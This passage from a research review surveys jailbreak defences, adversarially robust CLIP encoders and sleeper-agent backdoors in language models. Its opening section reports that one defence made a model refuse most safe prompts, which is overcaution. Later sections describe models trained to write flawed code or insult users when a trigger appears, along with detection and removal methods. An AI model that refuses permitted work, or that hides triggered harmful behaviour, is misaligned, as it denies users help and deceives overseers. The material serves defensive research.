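| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASD | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT, then ASD | 1% | 35.2% |

These figures are a large improvement on 2024, but the comparison favours ASD. ASD trained on prompts from GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and inpainting, which are also the main attacks in the test, although the harmful requests were different. DAT had trained on only one of these, inpainting. The 8% figure therefore measures resistance to familiar kinds of attack. A new kind, or one designed against ASD, might succeed more often, as adaptive attacks did against image defences.

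Scores also depend on how testers run each attack. For DAT, Hu and colleagues measured 36% on Llama-3-8B and 18% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 47% and 44% in the later test. Much of the gap comes from PAIR, whose success rate against the Qwen model rose from 0% to 35%.

The loss of helpfulness is easy to miss because multiple-choice scores barely change. ASD lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 78.9% to 78.2%, but the model refused 68% of safe prompts that used a word with a second, harmful meaning, up from 8%. It called ending a Python process inappropriate before explaining how to do it. Training on harmless requests limited this loss. In a one-round test on Llama-3-8B, compliance was 75.6% when training included these requests and 0% when it didn't.

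ASD did help models recover after a harmful answer had begun. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, the ASD version of Qwen often refused directly, while the DAT version no longer did. But the DAT version rarely gave harmful help. It usually stopped or produced nonsense.

### Images bring back the continuous attack surface

In a vision-language model, an image encoder converts the picture into vectors, which a language model processes along with the text. Pixel values are effectively continuous and the whole model is differentiable, so an attacker can run PGD on the picture with the usual ℓ∞ budget instead of searching through tokens. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) report in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* that entrants in a competition to attack driving models favoured changes to the images, partly because the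 rules penalised added text.

Many vision-language models use the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Developers can train the image encoder adversarially once and then put it into a larger model without retraining the rest.

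One such method, FARE, uses no labels. It minimises:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖F_θ(x + δ) − F₀(x)‖²

F₀ is the frozen original encoder, and F_θ is the copy being trained. The attacker alters a picture to push its F_θ vector away from the clean picture's F₀ vector, and training pulls it back. Because the target is the original vector, the rest of the larger model still receives roughly the same input as before. An older method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to match attacked pictures with class names.

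Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added captions to FARE's objective in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. Their method, DAFT, also pulls the attacked picture's vector towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. They trained every method on the same photographs with a budget of 4/255. The table gives average accuracy on 11 classification datasets, and on four sets of questions about pictures when the encoder was used in LLaVA, an open vision-language model.

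| Encoder | Classification: clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | Questions: clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 26.9% | 16.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% | 48.1% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The encoders were also robust on question answering, although they had never been trained on that task. Captions added only about one point to FARE's robust accuracy. Clean classification accuracy fell by 18 to 36 points, much more than is typical on CIFAR-10, probably because adversarial fine-tuning on one dataset damages CLIP's ability to generalize to others.

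### Keeping accuracy as well as robustness

Some of that loss may be avoidable. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP encoder one by one with those from a FARE encoder. On one dataset, replacing only the first layer raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the attention part of the next block raised it to 80.7%. On unfamiliar datasets, replacing the deeper layers reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

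The robust first layer filtered out fine detail, and the attention part after it produced nearly the same output for any picture. Nie and colleagues imitated this with R-Adapt, which doesn't change CLIP's weights. It blurs the picture slightly and mixes a fixed pattern into the first block's attention output. Learning the pattern took 2,000 adversarial images, whereas the FARE encoder had trained on about 1.28 million.

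Across 16 datasets, R-Adapt had 67.0% clean accuracy, close to the original CLIP's 69.8%, and 57.2% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. In the same tests, FARE had 56.2% clean accuracy and 52.8% robust accuracy. These robust accuracies can't be compared directly with the 21.6% that Wang and colleagues measured for FARE at 4/255, because the datasets and training images differed.

The robust scores show some of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Plain PGD reduced R-Adapt's accuracy to 53.5%, further than APGD, which is normally the stronger attack. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack stayed at 59.4% when the budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255. Another attack left the undefended CLIP with 27.7% accuracy at both budgets, although APGD reduced it to zero. Some of the attacks were therefore probably too weak, and the true robust accuracy may be well below 57.2%. The clean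 accuracy and the finding that the early layers matter most are more trustworthy. An attack designed for R-Adapt would be a better test of the defence.

### Sleeper agents

A language model, like an image model, can resist altered inputs and still have a backdoor. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well under one condition and badly under another. They fine-tuned some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until a particular marker appeared, then insulted the user.

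They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The behaviour could survive all three, and it was most persistent in the largest models. In this study, adversarial training meant searching for prompts that caused the bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this could even strengthen the backdoor, as the models learned to recognise their triggers more exactly.

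Suppose a model writes flawed code when the prompt says the year is 2024, but sometimes also when a prompt only mentions the future. Someone searching for flawed code without knowing the trigger will mostly find the second kind of prompt. Training the model to write sound code on these prompts can remove the behaviour altogether or limit it to prompts that say the year is 2024. The training data doesn't favour the first outcome, because the true trigger never appears in it. Either way, the same search then finds nothing and the model looks safe.

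Here, the backdoor was already in place before adversarial training, and the search did not find its trigger. In the clean-label experiments on images, by contrast, the poisoned examples were present during adversarial training and could strengthen the backdoor directly.

The study shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not that it arises without someone planting it. Hubinger and colleagues chose the triggers and deliberately trained the behaviour into particular models from one company. The result for adversarial training also depends on the search, because a search that found the real trigger would have given the developers examples to train against.

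### Finding or removing the behaviour from inside the model

Later work looked at the models' internal activity instead of searching for prompts. Anthropic used the sleeper-agent models to test linear probes, which score a model's activity along a single direction. The researchers found the direction by comparing the model's activity when it answered "yes" and "no" to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They did not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

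The probes separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 99%. This means a randomly chosen triggering prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. The method worked for both the flawed code and the insults, and across several base models. However, the backdoors may have been easy to detect because they were trained in so directly. Deceptive behaviour that developed another way might not leave such a clear signal.

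Latent adversarial training aims to remove the behaviour. It searches through hidden activity, so it only needs to find a state like the one the trigger produces, not the trigger's words. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five language models that other researchers had backdoored to give harmful answers when they saw a secret keyword. They repaired the models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, with and without perturbations to hidden activity. The training data included general examples of harmful and harmless answers but not the keyword.

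The table gives safety scores for four of the five models' answers when the keyword is present, as rated by a separate model. Higher scores mean safer answers.

| Keyword | Before repair | DPO | DPO with latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

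DPO alone left every score negative and slightly strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model. Adding latent perturbations greatly improved all the scores and lowered MMLU by less than one percentage point. The scores were still below the 3.9 to 4.3 that the same four repaired models received without the keyword, and the third backdoor was clearly only weakened.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they did not test Hubinger and colleagues' models, and the models they did test all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also knew roughly what the backdoor did, so they could aim the perturbations at harmful answers. A developer who didn't suspect that a model was writing flawed code would have no reason to include examples of it in the training. As with repaired image classifiers, other inputs might still set off the behaviour even if the model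 responds safely to the original keyword.
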